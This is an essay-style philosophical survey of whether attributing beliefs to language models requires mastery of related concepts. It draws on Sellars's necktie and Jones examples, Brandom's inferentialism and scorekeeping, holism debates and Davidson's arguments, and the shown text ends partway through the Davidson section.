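# Whether attributing beliefs to an AI system requires that it has mastered other concepts

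## Beliefs, concepts and talk about mental states

Philosophers disagree about what attributing a belief to something presupposes. Some hold that nothing can believe anything, or use the word "believe" with understanding, unless it has also mastered related concepts such as truth, error, seeing and wanting. Others attribute beliefs one at a time, without this condition, even to very simple devices. The disagreement is older than chatbots but applies directly to them, because the language models behind them, which are neural networks that learn to predict text, readily produce sentences that begin "I believe".

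A thermostat switches on the heat when the room drops to 60 degrees. A three-year-old who wants her ball says "I think it's in the box" and goes to the box. A language model with access to somebody's email writes "I believe the meeting is on Tuesday". The three behave alike up to a point. Each is in a state that depends on how things are (the temperature, where the ball went, the date in the email), and each does something suitable as a result. Each can also go wrong. The thermostat may leave the heat off in a cold room if there is a lamp under it, the child may look in the wrong place if somebody has moved the ball, and the model may give the wrong day if the email is out of date.

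"Does it really believe that?" can be a question about whether the system has a belief at all, whether it has the concepts in that belief (*cold*, *box*, *meeting*, *Tuesday*), or whether it understands the word "believe" or "think". The last question arises only for the child and the model, since the thermostat doesn't use language. People often take an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. For example, they may grant that a system has the belief because it uses "I believe" fluently, or deny that it believes anything because it makes a mistake about Tuesdays.

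### What a belief is

Philosophers use "belief" more broadly than ordinary English does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) and Mandelbaum and Ballarini's *Belief* (2025) define it in almost the same words, as roughly the attitude we have whenever we take something to be the case or regard it as true. In this sense people believe that they have heads and that the coffee mug is on the desk, even though they neither doubt these things nor reflect on them. In conversation, by contrast, "I believe the meeting is on Tuesday" usually signals that the speaker is not quite sure. "The meeting is on Tuesday" would express the belief just as well, so using the word "believe" is no special sign that the speaker has a belief.

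Most philosophers class belief as a *propositional attitude*: a stance that a subject takes towards a proposition, which is what a sentence expresses. Reports of these attitudes have the general form "S A's that P", as in "Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life". Somebody else may doubt, fear or believe the same proposition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* sorts these stances into belief-like ones (believing, suspecting, expecting) and desire-like ones (wishing, hoping, wanting). Belief-like attitudes are supposed to fit the world, so a person who believes that it is raining when it is dry has made a mistake, whereas a person who wants rain on a dry day has not.

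Beliefs also help explain conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Kai, who reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, doesn't think about it for several days, and then mentions it to a daughter while they watch a video about molluscs. Kai retained something from the reading that helps explain the remark. Functionalists, who identify a mental state by its typical causes and effects, commonly associate four such connections with belief: attentive perception produces beliefs about what is perceived; beliefs produce further beliefs that plainly follow from them; a belief about how to get something, together with a desire for it, produces an intention to act; and a belief tends to produce a sincere assertion when the occasion calls for one. The child with the ball shows all four in a modest way. The model plainly produces the assertion, but how far it shows the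 other three needs investigation.

Belief is a state of taking something to be true, which can be mistaken and which helps to explain what its holder says or does. Accounts differ on what this state consists in. On a representational account, the holder has something inside it that stands for the fact and plays the right part in its thinking. On a dispositional account, what counts is the holder's overall pattern of actual and potential behaviour. Rudolfo, an imaginary alien who arrives by spacecraft and becomes a successful American tax lawyer, illustrates the difference. A dispositionalist can credit him with beliefs about tax deadlines without looking inside his head, while a representationalist has to suppose that he has suitable internal representations.

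### What a concept is

Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Concepts*, call concepts the building blocks of thoughts and describe three views of what they are. On the first, concepts are mental representations, something like words in an inner code. The entry on concepts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats this as the standard view in that field. On the second, concepts are abilities, so having the concept *cat* might mean being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them. On the third, concepts are abstract objects, the meanings of words, which thinkers "grasp". The choice of view affects whether an investigator should look inside the system or at what it can do, but all three fit a neutral definition of a concept as what a thinker must have to think of something as a thing of a certain kind.

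On this formula, having a concept takes more than responding to the things it applies to. In *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, Robert Brandom asks what separates a person who reports that something is red from a parrot trained to say "That's red" in front of red things. Both respond reliably to red things, but iron also responds reliably to damp by rusting, and nobody credits iron with the concept of damp. Brandom's answer, which he takes from the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, is that the person, unlike the parrot, treats "That's red" as ruling out "That's green", as following from "That's scarlet" and as implying "That's coloured".

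These connections make up a sentence's *inferential role*: what it follows from, what follows from it and what it rules out. Brandom takes an exact test for sameness of role from the early work of the logician Gottlob Frege. Two sentences have the same role if swapping one for the other never turns a good inference into a bad one. In Frege's example, a report of the Greek victory over Persia at Plataea has the same role in the active and passive voice, despite the difference in emphasis. Mastering these roles means being able to tell good inferences from bad in practice, which a speaker can do without being able to state any rules. If concepts work like this, Brandom argues, nobody can have just one.

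*Holism* is the stronger thesis that the content of a belief or concept depends on its relations to many others. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's illustration, Ani and Sanjay both believe that salmon are fish, but Ani thinks that whales are fish too and Sanjay does not. An atomist would say that they share the belief about salmon, while a holist would say that their beliefs about salmon differ slightly. The holist argues that if Ani's other opinions changed gradually until she took "fish" to mean any Earthly animal in regular contact with Martians, she and Sanjay would clearly mean different things by "salmon are fish", yet no single change seems to be the one that ended the shared belief. One objection is that Shakespeare and a modern physician obviously seem to share the belief that blood is red, although they disagree about nearly everything else to do with blood. A holist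 needs to explain which differences matter and which are slight, and according to the encyclopedia nobody has produced an influential account of this.

Holism by itself does not count against attributing beliefs to machines. Millière and Buckner (2026) report in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever use it to argue for attributing beliefs to language models. Cappelen and Dever argue that we are justified in saying that a model answers questions, and that answering makes sense only alongside beliefs and intentions, so we are justified in attributing those as well. A sceptic who finds that the model lacks these connected states can reason in the opposite direction and conclude that it was never really answering.

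### Three requirements

*Mental-state talk* is the use of words such as "believe", "know", "think", "want" and "see" about oneself or others. On the *prerequisite view*, a system has beliefs, or engages in mental-state talk, only if it has mastered a web of other concepts. On the opposing *piecemeal view*, we may attribute mental states one by one, without requiring a general list of other abilities, and some of its defenders attribute them even to a thermostat. The prerequisite view has three versions, each with different requirements.

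- The *content requirement*: to believe something, a subject must have the concepts in that belief and the concepts connected with them. Believing that a tie is green takes the concept *green*, and with it some grasp that green is a colour and that what is green all over is not red.
- The *reflective requirement*: to believe anything at all, a subject must have the concept of belief. The three-year-old believes that her ball is in the box only if she also grasps that somebody could think so and be wrong.
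- The *word requirement*: to say "believe" with understanding, a speaker must have other concepts, some mental and some not. Whoever says "I believe the meeting is on Tuesday" and understands it must appreciate that believing is different from wanting, that a believer can be mistaken, and that a look at the calendar might settle the matter.

A system could meet one of these requirements and fail another. A two-year-old may know what fits into what, and that a ball stays put when the lid of its box closes, and so meet the content requirement for beliefs about balls and boxes. It is doubtful that she has the concept of belief, since many developmental psychologists have held that children do not recognise that beliefs can be false until they are at least three, although some infant studies suggest an earlier age. If she lacks the concept, then under the reflective requirement she has no beliefs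 about her ball. She might also learn to say "I think" only to sound less definite, in which case she would fail the word requirement whether or not she has beliefs.

A language model could present the opposite combination. Suppose it uses "believe" correctly across thousands of sentences. Its answers allow that Ana may be wrong if she merely believes the shop is open, but not if she knows it is. Suppose also that nothing in the model amounts to taking it to be true that the meeting is on Tuesday. If its handling of the word counts as understanding, the model satisfies the word requirement but lacks the belief that its sentence about the meeting appears to express. Some will reply that this combination is impossible because understanding a word already involves having beliefs. That may be right, but it is a further premise that needs its own defence.

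The requirements are much stronger in combination. Under the content requirement alone, a creature that thinks only about balls and boxes needs no mental concepts. With the reflective requirement added, it also needs the concept of belief. If that concept requires the concepts of truth and error, as a holist about concepts will probably say, then a single belief about a ball requires all three. A philosopher who rejects the reflective requirement can therefore accept that having one concept requires having others, and still deny that a believer must understand belief.

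"Requires other concepts" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a thinker who has a concept needs some others, whichever they are, or that every thinker who has it needs the same particular others. Brandom's argument supports the first, weaker reading, since he asks for mastery of at least some of a concept's inferential relations. The claim that nobody understands "believe" without the concepts of seeing and wanting is of the stronger kind, and it requires an argument about those two concepts in particular.

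### Two senses of "prior"

When philosophers say that one concept is prior to another, they may mean that thinkers acquire it earlier, or that the other presupposes it, so that nobody could have the other without it. A concept can be prior in one sense but not the other. Most children learn "dog" before "triangle", but someone could understand what a triangle is without knowing what a dog is. The concepts of buying and selling presuppose each other, since no one buys unless someone sells, and a child may well come to understand both in the same week.

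Evidence about the order in which children learn concepts directly shows only which concepts come first. If every child understood "want" before "think", that might reflect how often parents use the words or how easily a bystander can see what somebody wants. It would not establish that thinking presupposes wanting. The order of learning can still count against a claim about presupposition. A child who clearly had the concept of belief and clearly lacked the concept of desire would be a counterexample to the claim that belief requires desire as a concept. But a defender of the claim can always answer that a child without the concept of desire has only some forerunner of the concept of belief, and the observations alone will not decide who is right.

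People may also acquire concepts gradually. A small child learns to say "Daddy is a doctor" with hardly any idea of what a doctor is, and years later understands it fully. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed that at some point in between, the child is best described as "half" believing it, meaning that she can rule out some, but not all, of the possibilities in which Daddy is not a doctor. If the concept of belief and related concepts develop in the same way, there may be no time at which one was complete and the next had not begun to form.

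### What a language model is

A language model is an artificial neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections that each have a numerical weight. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. After "To be or not to", for example, it should give "be" most of the probability. Developers train the network by adjusting the weights in small steps to improve its predictions, often on trillions of words of text. The trained network continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions, so developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on sample conversations and on responses that people have ranked.

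Later experiments examine what happens between input and output. The network converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises it layer by layer using information from other tokens. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the vector for "it" can come to reflect that "it" refers to the class. These numbers are the model's *activations*. Researchers read them with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to recover a piece of information from them, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. A successful probe shows only that the information is present. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to alter the activations. In one experiment that Millière and Buckner describe, erasing the information about whether the subject was singular or plural made the model worse at choosing between "is" and "are", which is good evidence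 that the model had been relying on it.

Millière and Buckner also warn against assuming that a model first trained to predict tokens does nothing else. The training objective shaped the network but does not fully describe what the network learned to do. Neither a model's training in next-word prediction nor its fluency is therefore enough to show whether it has beliefs.

### What each kind of evidence can bear on

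The three requirements are claims about presupposition, and the main evidence for or against them is philosophical argument. Studies of children show the order in which people learn to use and understand mental-state words. These studies often use the *false-belief task*, which tests whether someone can predict what a person with a mistaken belief will do or say. Researchers give similar tasks to language models, and the results bear most directly on the word requirement, because they show how a model handles belief, knowledge and error in language. Neither success nor failure is conclusive. A model may succeed because the test items were in its training text, or because it relies on a superficial cue that correlates with the right answer. It may also fail for a reason unrelated to the ability being tested, such as the way the task is presented.

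Experiments on activations bear on whether a model has a belief and whether the words "I believe" are connected to that belief. How much weight the experiments deserve depends on the account of belief. A representationalist will want to know whether an internal state tracks what is true and guides what the model writes. For a dispositionalist, who credited Rudolfo with beliefs without examining him, the findings matter only to the extent that they help predict how the model would behave in untested circumstances.

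On some views, having thoughts also requires *grounding*, which is whatever ties a symbol to the thing it is about, other than its relations to other symbols. On these views, a model could have the inferential role of "Tuesday" exactly right and still have no thoughts about Tuesday, because nothing connects its symbols to the days of the week. Studies of people who learned words without the matching perception can test how much of a word's meaning language alone supplies, but they cannot settle whether meaning requires a tie to the world.

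## Sellars's argument that no concept can be had alone

In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, a set of lectures from 1956, Sellars gave the classic argument that nobody can have just one concept. He was attacking what he called the Myth of the Given, the idea that our knowledge of the world rests on a kind of awareness that takes no learning. On a simple version of that idea, people get the concept *green* by noticing green things and the concept *red* by noticing red things, and could have either without the other. Sellars argued that a person must already have the concept *green* to notice that something is green, as opposed to merely being affected by it.

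Brandom, whose own account builds on Sellars's essay, complains in *Overcoming a Dualism of Concepts and Causes* that its order is so convoluted that few readers could say at the end exactly what givenness is. But the part about concepts is short and uses a necktie as its main example.

### The necktie shop

John works in a necktie shop. He learned colour words in the usual way, except that he has never looked at anything in unusual light. Every evening he goes through his stock saying "This is red" and "That is green", and anybody there nods. Then somebody invents electric lighting, and John is the last in the neighbourhood to install it. His neighbour Jim comes in for a tie, and John offers him one that he says is green. Jim says it isn't and takes him outside, where John sees that it is blue.

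John tries to defend what he said by suggesting that electricity might change the colour of ties, and that they change back in daylight. Jim replies that this would be a strange kind of change. John objects that surely they saw that the tie was green inside. Jim says they didn't, because it wasn't green, and you can't see what isn't so.

The next time someone indoors asks what colour the tie is, John stifles his impulse to say "green" and says "blue". He is inferring the colour from what happened last time, not reporting what he sees, and he doesn't yet know any other report to make about the tie's colour. Later he learns to say "It looks green, but take it outside and see."

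According to Sellars, John says "It looks green" when he would have said "It is green" but has some reason, such as the lamp, not to endorse that claim. Jim can make the same distinction when he describes John's experience. If Jim says "John sees that the tie is green", he attributes to John's experience the claim that the tie is green, and he endorses that claim himself. If he says "The tie looks green to John", he attributes the same claim to the experience but does not endorse it. An empiricist might say instead that "It looks green" reports a smaller and safer fact than the tie's being green, and that people build up the concept of being green from such facts.

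In support of this account, Sellars points out that a tie can look red without looking crimson, scarlet or any other particular shade. That would be puzzling if looking red were a natural fact about the tie and the viewer. It makes sense if looking red involves a claim, since claims can be unspecific. Someone can believe that Cleopatra's Needle is tall without believing that it is any particular height.

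If Sellars is right, "looks green" presupposes "is green", because nobody can withhold a claim they are unable to make. He agrees that red things are necessarily those that would look red to standard observers in standard conditions, but this can't define "red", because "standard conditions" just means conditions in which things look what they are.

The concept of being green has presuppositions too. Having it involves being able to tell the colours of things by looking, which requires knowing where to put something to find out its colour. A speaker who says "This is green" in front of green things in daylight must also know that daylight is the right light for judging colour. That takes some understanding of daylight and lamps, and of the fact that ties don't change colour when people carry them through a door. Sellars therefore concludes that nobody has the concept *green* by itself, but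 only together with "a whole battery of concepts" to which it belongs.

John, before he had electric light, seems to be a counterexample. He called green ties "green", everybody agreed with him, and he had never had any reason to think about lighting, yet he seems to have had some idea what green was. In a footnote he added in 1963, Sellars allowed for such a person by distinguishing a rudimentary concept of green, which somebody could learn without learning to talk about how things look, from a richer one, on which "It is green" can be challenged with "It merely looks green". But he insisted that even the rudimentary concept requires a battery of other concepts.

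Given this concession, the point about lighting supports a claim only about the richer concept. Sellars does not say in the footnote which other concepts the rudimentary one requires, or why. The most likely reason is that understanding one colour word involves knowing that it rules out others. John is confused when he sees the tie in daylight because he takes "green" to rule out "blue" and assumes that ties keep their colour. If he had called the tie green and blue all over at once, we would doubt that he had understood either word.

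### The regress

Sellars holds that to have the concept *green*, a learner must know which circumstances are right for judging colours. To recognise those circumstances, she must notice that things around her have certain perceptible characteristics, including colours. He points out that this seems to make it impossible to acquire a first colour concept, because the learner would already need colour concepts to do so.

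Sellars answers that learners begin with habits. A child learns to say "green" when her father holds up a lettuce and "red" when he holds up a tomato. She learns not to say both of the same thing, and later to take a sock to the window before saying whether it is black or blue. She can pick up each habit without having mastered the concepts, and in almost any order. She has the concept *green* only when she has enough of these habits and they work together, and by then she has *red* and *black* as well. The regress arises only if a learner must master one concept before starting on the next, and Sellars denies that she must.

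That does stop the regress, but Sellars puts it too strongly. He says that there is an important sense in which one has no concept of the observable properties of things "unless one has them all". Taken literally, this means that a child who has mastered every colour word except "purple" has no colour concepts until she learns that one, and then acquires them all at once. This is hard to believe, and the argument doesn't need it. Like the child who half believes that Daddy is a doctor, a learner might have a partial concept of green that improves as she acquires others. Concepts can depend on one another while all of them are incomplete.

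It is harder to explain why adding habits to habits should ever produce a concept. Iron rusts in damp, expands in heat and bends under a heavy load, but having three responses brings it no closer to having concepts than having one. Sellars requires the learner to *know* that daylight is the right light, but knowing is already conceptual, so a sceptic will ask how she got from habit to knowledge. Part of the answer must be that the habits bear on one another. When the child says "black" in the hall and then "blue" at the window, she treats the first answer as a mistake that the second corrects. Iron does nothing comparable, but a sceptic can describe the child's correction as one more habit. Brandom's development of the argument is largely an attempt to say what is involved besides habit.

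A language model's training also consists of many small adjustments, none of which amounts to learning a concept. On Sellars's account, this does not count against the model's having concepts, since a child learns piecemeal too. Whether the model has concepts depends on whether the results of its training fit together in the right way.

### Jones and the word "think"

Later in the essay, Sellars turns from words like "green" to words for thoughts. In what he calls a piece of anthropological science fiction, he imagines prehistoric people who talk only about public things, such as the river, an axe or what a neighbour did. He calls their language Rylean, after the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who had analysed much of our talk about minds as talk about what people do and would do. Its basic vocabulary is narrow, but these people can say a lot because they also have "and", "or", "not", "all"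 and "some", and can say what would happen if things were different.

Sellars then imagines that they learn to talk about language itself, so they can say what somebody's words mean and whether a statement is true. They also learn to explain what they observe by something they don't observe, with crude theories about, for instance, why two things that look alike behave differently.

A genius called Jones then tries to explain why people behave intelligently even when they are silent. When someone thinks a problem through aloud, the talk seems to guide the action. Jones suggests that something like talk also goes on inside silent people, and that speech is the last stage of a process that begins with these inner episodes, which he calls thoughts. On his account, if a hungry man says "Here is an edible object" and eats it, the thought and his hunger made him eat, not the spoken sentence. Because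 Jones models thoughts on speech, he can say that they have meanings and are about things, as sentences do. He limits the comparison by adding that inner speech involves no hidden tongue moving and makes no sound.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* compares this to the way physicists posit particles to explain what they can observe. At first, Jones's theory is mainly useful for understanding other people. Tom watches Dick look at the sky and fetch his cloak, and says "Dick is thinking that it will rain". Dick could reach the same conclusion about himself from the same evidence, but Jones trains him to speak without consulting it. Jones applauds when Dick says "I am thinking that it will rain" and Dick's behaviour strongly supports this, and frowns when it doesn't. Dick learns to report his thoughts fairly reliably without first observing his own behaviour, so a word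 that began as part of a theory can now also be used to make reports.

Sellars can therefore accept that people know their own thoughts in a way that others do not. He denies only that the concept of thought comes from this private knowledge. Dick's behaviour still counts as evidence for or against his reports of his own thoughts, and those reports can be wrong.

The story gives the fullest version of the word requirement. To say "I think it will rain" with understanding, a speaker must already be able to talk about rain and other public things, use words like "not" and "if", say what words mean and whether statements are true, and explain behaviour by something unobserved. The thoughts in Jones's theory are passing episodes, whereas a belief lasts while its holder is asleep or busy. But it would be easy to extend the theory to beliefs by treating the belief that it will rain as a lasting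 state that shows itself in such thoughts and in what the person says and does.

The story doesn't imply that people need the concept of thought to think. If Jones is right, his neighbours were having thoughts before he proposed his theory, just as air consisted of molecules before anyone proposed that it did. Sellars thus supports the word requirement but not the reflective requirement, which the American philosopher Donald Davidson later argued for.

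Sellars's story, which he calls a myth, shows how people with these resources could come to talk about thoughts without starting by looking into their own minds. It is not a claim about prehistory or the order in which children learn, and it does not show that people need all of these resources to talk about thoughts. For that, Sellars relies on the further claim that words like "means" apply primarily to speech, and that we understand the meaning of thoughts on the model of speech. On the traditional view, speech is meaningful because it expresses thoughts that are already about something, so someone who holds this view can accept that Jones's route is possible but deny that it is the only one.

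Jones also mentions the man's hunger in his explanation, because the thought that something is edible wouldn't make a man eat if he had no wish for food. This suggests that anyone who explains actions by thoughts needs some idea of people's goals. But Sellars doesn't argue that Jones must think of hunger as a state of mind, so the story only slightly supports the claim that "think" presupposes "want".

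### Keeping score

Brandom asks what the child with the sock has that iron and the trained parrot lack. Part of his answer is inferential role, since the parrot draws no conclusions from "That's red". He adds that inferential role is a matter of what speakers owe and what they have a right to, which he calls commitment and entitlement in *Making It Explicit* (1994).

A speaker who asserts a claim undertakes a *commitment* to it. She has to accept what follows from it, and defend it or take it back if someone challenges her. She has *entitlement* to the claim if she has adequate grounds for it, such as having looked in good light or heard it from someone reliable. Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. This explains how people can contradict themselves. A man who says that a tie is both green all over and blue all over has undertaken both commitments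 but is entitled to neither.

People in a conversation keep track of these commitments and entitlements, both their own and other people's, much as players keep score in a game. Every assertion changes the score. There is no official scorer, and Jim's tally of John's commitments may differ from John's own, because Jim uses his own beliefs to work out what follows from John's claims.

Brandom explains words like "believe" in the same terms. When Jim says "John believes that the tie is green", he attributes a commitment to John without undertaking it himself. When Jim says "John knows that the tie is green", he attributes to John both the commitment and entitlement to it, and undertakes the commitment himself. This extends Sellars's idea that a speaker endorses a claim by using "sees" and withholds endorsement by using "looks".

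Suppose that John, under his new lamp, says to Jim "I believe the tie is green". Jim might keep score as follows.

| What happens | John's commitment | Is John entitled to it? | Jim's own commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| John makes his claim while looking at the tie | The tie is green | Yes, as far as Jim can tell | None yet |
| Jim remembers that some blue ties look green under such lamps | The tie is green | Not without a better look | None yet |
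| Jim takes the tie out into daylight | The tie is green | No | The tie is blue |
| John comes outside too and says "I believed it was green" | The tie is blue | Yes | The tie is blue |

John's opening remark also commits him to the tie being coloured and not being blue all over, whether or not he has thought about this. "I believe" makes the claim more cautious but doesn't cancel it, so he could hardly add "but it isn't green". When he says "I believed", he attributes the old commitment to himself without renewing it. A speaker who has mastered "believe" can see that "I believed it was green" is compatible with "It was blue all along", and that "I knew it was green" is not.

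So John must understand more than the inferential role of "green". He must also understand that a claim can be wrong and that Jim may not share it, and he must know what would count for or against it, in this case a look in good light. On this account, the idea of error is essential to understanding "believe". Seeing is one source of entitlement, although someone who learned everything from reliable witnesses might manage without it. Wanting plays no part in the example, and anyone who thinks it is just as necessary has to argue for that separately, perhaps from the way beliefs help explain what people do.

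### Do language models make commitments?

A language model will usually conclude that a green tie is coloured and that it isn't blue all over. If inferential role is what makes a concept, this seems to be some evidence that the model has the concept of green. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, propose Brandom's theory as an account of meaning for these systems. The usual choice is *distributional semantics*, on which a word's meaning is the pattern of contexts it occurs in, but they think it can't adequately explain how current models behave. They also reject the view that a sentence's meaning is the conditions under which it is true, because they think it would make the models' language meaningless, which they find counterintuitive. Brandom starts from the norms for using sentences rather than from speakers' mental states, so they argue that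 his theory lets them stay neutral on whether a model has intentions.

The appeal to intuition is weak, since critics dispute whether the output means anything. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* defends the conclusion that Arai and Tsugawa find counterintuitive, and rejects the reply that conceptual roles could supply the meaning. It explains the intuition by arguing that meaningless output can still seem meaningful, and that readers can even gain knowledge from it.

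An inferentialist also has to say where the norms come from. Arai and Tsugawa look to the stage of training in which people rank a model's responses. Developers use the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each response a score. They adjust it to make the following quantity as small as possible:

L(θ) = −E[ln σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))]

In this formula, x is the prompt, y₁ is the response that people preferred, y₂ is the one they liked less, and r is the score, which depends on the reward model's adjustable weights, θ. The function σ turns the difference between the scores into a number between 0 and 1, and E is the average over all the comparisons. The quantity shrinks as the preferred response's score rises relative to the other's. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier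 behaviour.

People's judgements of better and worse therefore shape what the model writes, but they correct it only coarsely. A rater may prefer an answer because it follows from the evidence or because it is politer, and we can't tell which from the score alone. Jim, by contrast, tells John what is wrong with his claim and expects him to take it back. Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge tensions between Brandom's theory and how these networks process language, and say that their proposal needs further empirical work.

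Sambrotta's *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"* (2026) takes the opposite side. The paper it discusses argues that language models do not take part in the practice of giving and asking for reasons, and Sambrotta agrees. Both rely on the distinction between following a rule and merely behaving in accordance with one. On this view, a model's sentences may fit the pattern of good inference perfectly, but only because the model reproduces statistical regularities in text. Children learn to speak among people who treat them as answerable for what they say, and no amount of statistical training can replace that upbringing.

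Chatbots do give reasons, respond to challenges and withdraw claims. Sambrotta regards all this as simulated assertion and considers some alternatives. One is that the chatbot speaks on someone's behalf, as a spokesman does, but in an ordinary chat it is unclear who that would be. Another is that it is a beginner, like a small child who half grasps the rules. Sambrotta rejects this too, arguing that a model has no partial grasp of the norms of inference and responds only to norms about which words go together. Sambrotta favours the view that users engage in make-believe, treating the output as if somebody responsible had asserted it.

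The argument from statistics has two weaknesses. First, Millière and Buckner warn that a model's training objective does not fully describe what the model learned to do. Second, if a child can develop concepts from trained habits, as Sellars's own answer to the regress holds, then a model's starting from something less than concepts does not show that it never acquired them.

The point about answerability is stronger. When John has to take back what he said about the tie, customers trust him a little less, and he has reason to be more careful. A model has no obvious equivalent. If a system keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, nobody can hold it to what it wrote earlier. People could try if it kept a lasting record, but it might still have nothing to lose.

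Some inferentialists nevertheless think that machines could grasp concepts. Brandom distinguishes *sentience*, the awareness that animals have, from *sapience*, the ability to grasp concepts and take part in reasoning. Many philosophers assume that sapience requires sentience. Sambrotta cites recent proposals that it does not, including Ryan Simonelli's *Sapience without Sentience* (2026), which takes an inferentialist approach to language models. Sambrotta replies that models lack more than sentience, because they cannot be responsible for a claim in the way that reasoning requires. Pete Wolfendale takes a middle position, which Belshaw sums up in the title *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it"*. In Brandom's terms, this could mean that people treat a model's sentences as moves in the game, by challenging them and drawing conclusions from them, although the model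 undertakes no commitments.

Sambrotta also holds that output alone can never show that a system understands, so conversation cannot test this position. The position raises the question of how we know that other people undertake commitments, since we judge this largely by what they say and do. On Brandom's account, a good deal depends on whether a model can keep score, which means tracking who has claimed what and revising that record when someone loses the right to a claim. Tests can examine this ability, but the two sides could agree on the results and still disagree about whether a system that keeps score well is itself responsible for anything it says.

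### Does holism leave anyone sharing a concept?

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected to this approach in *Holism* (1992). Suppose that what somebody means by "green" depends on all the inferences they would make with it. John now infers from "It looks green in my shop" that the tie may be blue, but a customer who knows nothing about lamps doesn't, so they have different concepts of green. Since any two people differ over something, no two people share any concept, and nobody keeps a concept for long. John and Jim couldn't have disagreed about the tie, because Jim's "It isn't green" would not have denied what John meant by "It is green".

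An obvious reply to this problem is that only some inferences contribute to a word's meaning. Perhaps "Green things are coloured" is part of the meaning of "green" but "Ties look different under lamps" is not. This reply requires a principled distinction between inferences that hold because of what words mean and those that hold because of how the world is. W. V. Quine had argued influentially that there is no such distinction, and Fodor and Lepore think that holists, who tend to agree with Quine, are not entitled to draw one.

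Many holists reply that people don't need exactly the same concepts, only similar ones. John and the customer agree that green rules out red, that grass is green, and that carrying a tie through a door doesn't change its colour. Their inferences overlap so much that the difference over lamps rarely matters. Fodor and Lepore answer that this reply assumes the similarity it was supposed to explain. We can say that both take "green" to rule out "red" only if they mean the same by "red", and on the holist's own theory they don't.

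The reply doesn't need that assumption if we compare patterns instead of counting shared inferences. We can tell from the layout of the streets that two maps show the same town, even if their labels are in different languages. Similarly, we could compare how each person's colour concepts relate to one another without first matching any of one person's concepts to another's. The philosopher Paul Churchland defended this kind of approach for neural networks, but it leaves open how much similarity is enough.

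Brandom answers that communication does not require identical concepts. Jim has to be able to work out what John's claim commits John to, and what would follow from it if Jim accepted it himself. He can do both even if he knows that John has odd opinions about electricity.

Fodor and Lepore's objection is strongest against the claim that every inference helps to fix a concept. Sellars's conclusion about *green* needs only a weaker claim. John and the customer may have somewhat different batteries of concepts, and each may have enough to count as having the concept *green*. But John once suspected that electricity changes the colour of ties, and if nobody can say which connections are essential, a single odd inference like his is a poor reason for denying that a language model has the concept.

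## Davidson's argument that a believer needs the concept of belief

In Sellars's story, Jones's neighbours were thinking long before any of them had the idea of a thought. Davidson held that this could not happen. The main claim of his essay "Thought and Talk" (1975), which came out in Portuguese as *Pensamento e fala* (2013), is that nobody can have thoughts without interpreting somebody else's speech. "Rational Animals" (1982) gives a fuller argument for this, which runs roughly as follows:

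1. Every propositional attitude, such as a hope or a fear, requires beliefs, and every belief requires many others.
2. To have a belief, a creature must have the concept of belief (the reflective requirement).
3. To have the concept of belief, a creature must have language.

It follows that only creatures with language believe, want, hope or fear anything.

Davidson put "argument" in quotation marks because he thought readers could challenge several of the steps. He concluded that a thinker must be able to express many thoughts and to interpret the speech and thoughts of others. He did not claim that thinking is silent talking, or that every thought needs a sentence to express it. Nor did he think that speakers must share a language. If the only two people in the world were a Sherpa speaker and an English speaker, they could still come to understand each other.

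### The dog at the wrong tree

The first premise is a version of the content requirement, and Davidson argued for it with a story from the American philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a neighbour's cat towards an oak. The cat swerves at the last moment and goes up a maple, but the dog doesn't see this, paws at the oak and barks into its branches. Malcolm thought anyone watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and would almost certainly be right.

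Davidson points out that the oak is also the oldest tree in sight. A person could believe that the cat went up the oak without believing that it went up the oldest tree in sight, and this sensitivity to description is one of the marks of talk about belief. It is hard to make sense of asking which of these the dog believes. Even if we say only that the dog believes, of that tree, that the cat went up it, the dog must still think of the tree in some way. Davidson doubts that the dog can think of it as a tree without having many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need soil and water, and burn. He gives no fixed list, but he says that without a good number of such beliefs there would be no reason to call the dog's belief a belief about a tree.

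Someone who thinks the dog has beliefs could answer that it classifies the oak in its own way, perhaps as a thing that cats can climb and dogs can't, and that English has no word for this category. The belief would then be hard to report, but that wouldn't show that the dog lacks it. Davidson conceded that such considerations suggest only that there can't be *much* thought without language.

Davidson also took seriously that we explain what dogs do by attributing beliefs and desires to them, and have no better method. He replied that somebody who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might do best to suppose that one wanted to destroy an aeroplane and believed it could do so by turning left. This observer would be justified but wrong. The missile moves as it does because the people who designed it had that desire and those beliefs. Davidson admitted that the comparison is limited, because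 many animals behave in far more varied ways than missiles. To deny that animals have beliefs, he needed to find something that thought requires and that only language supplies.

### The coin in the pocket

His candidate was the concept of belief, and he supported the second premise with an argument about surprise. Suppose Davidson believes there is a coin in his pocket, then empties it and is surprised to find no coin. According to Davidson, surprise requires more than believing first that there is a coin and then that there isn't. He must be aware of the contrast between what he believed and what he now believes, and so must believe that his earlier belief was false. That is a belief about a belief, which requires the concept of belief.

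So far this shows only that anyone who is surprised has the concept of belief. Davidson adds that having any belief requires having a general stock of beliefs, and that anyone with such a stock is liable to be surprised in this way. He does not claim that thinkers always reflect on what they think, or that each belief comes with a further belief about it.

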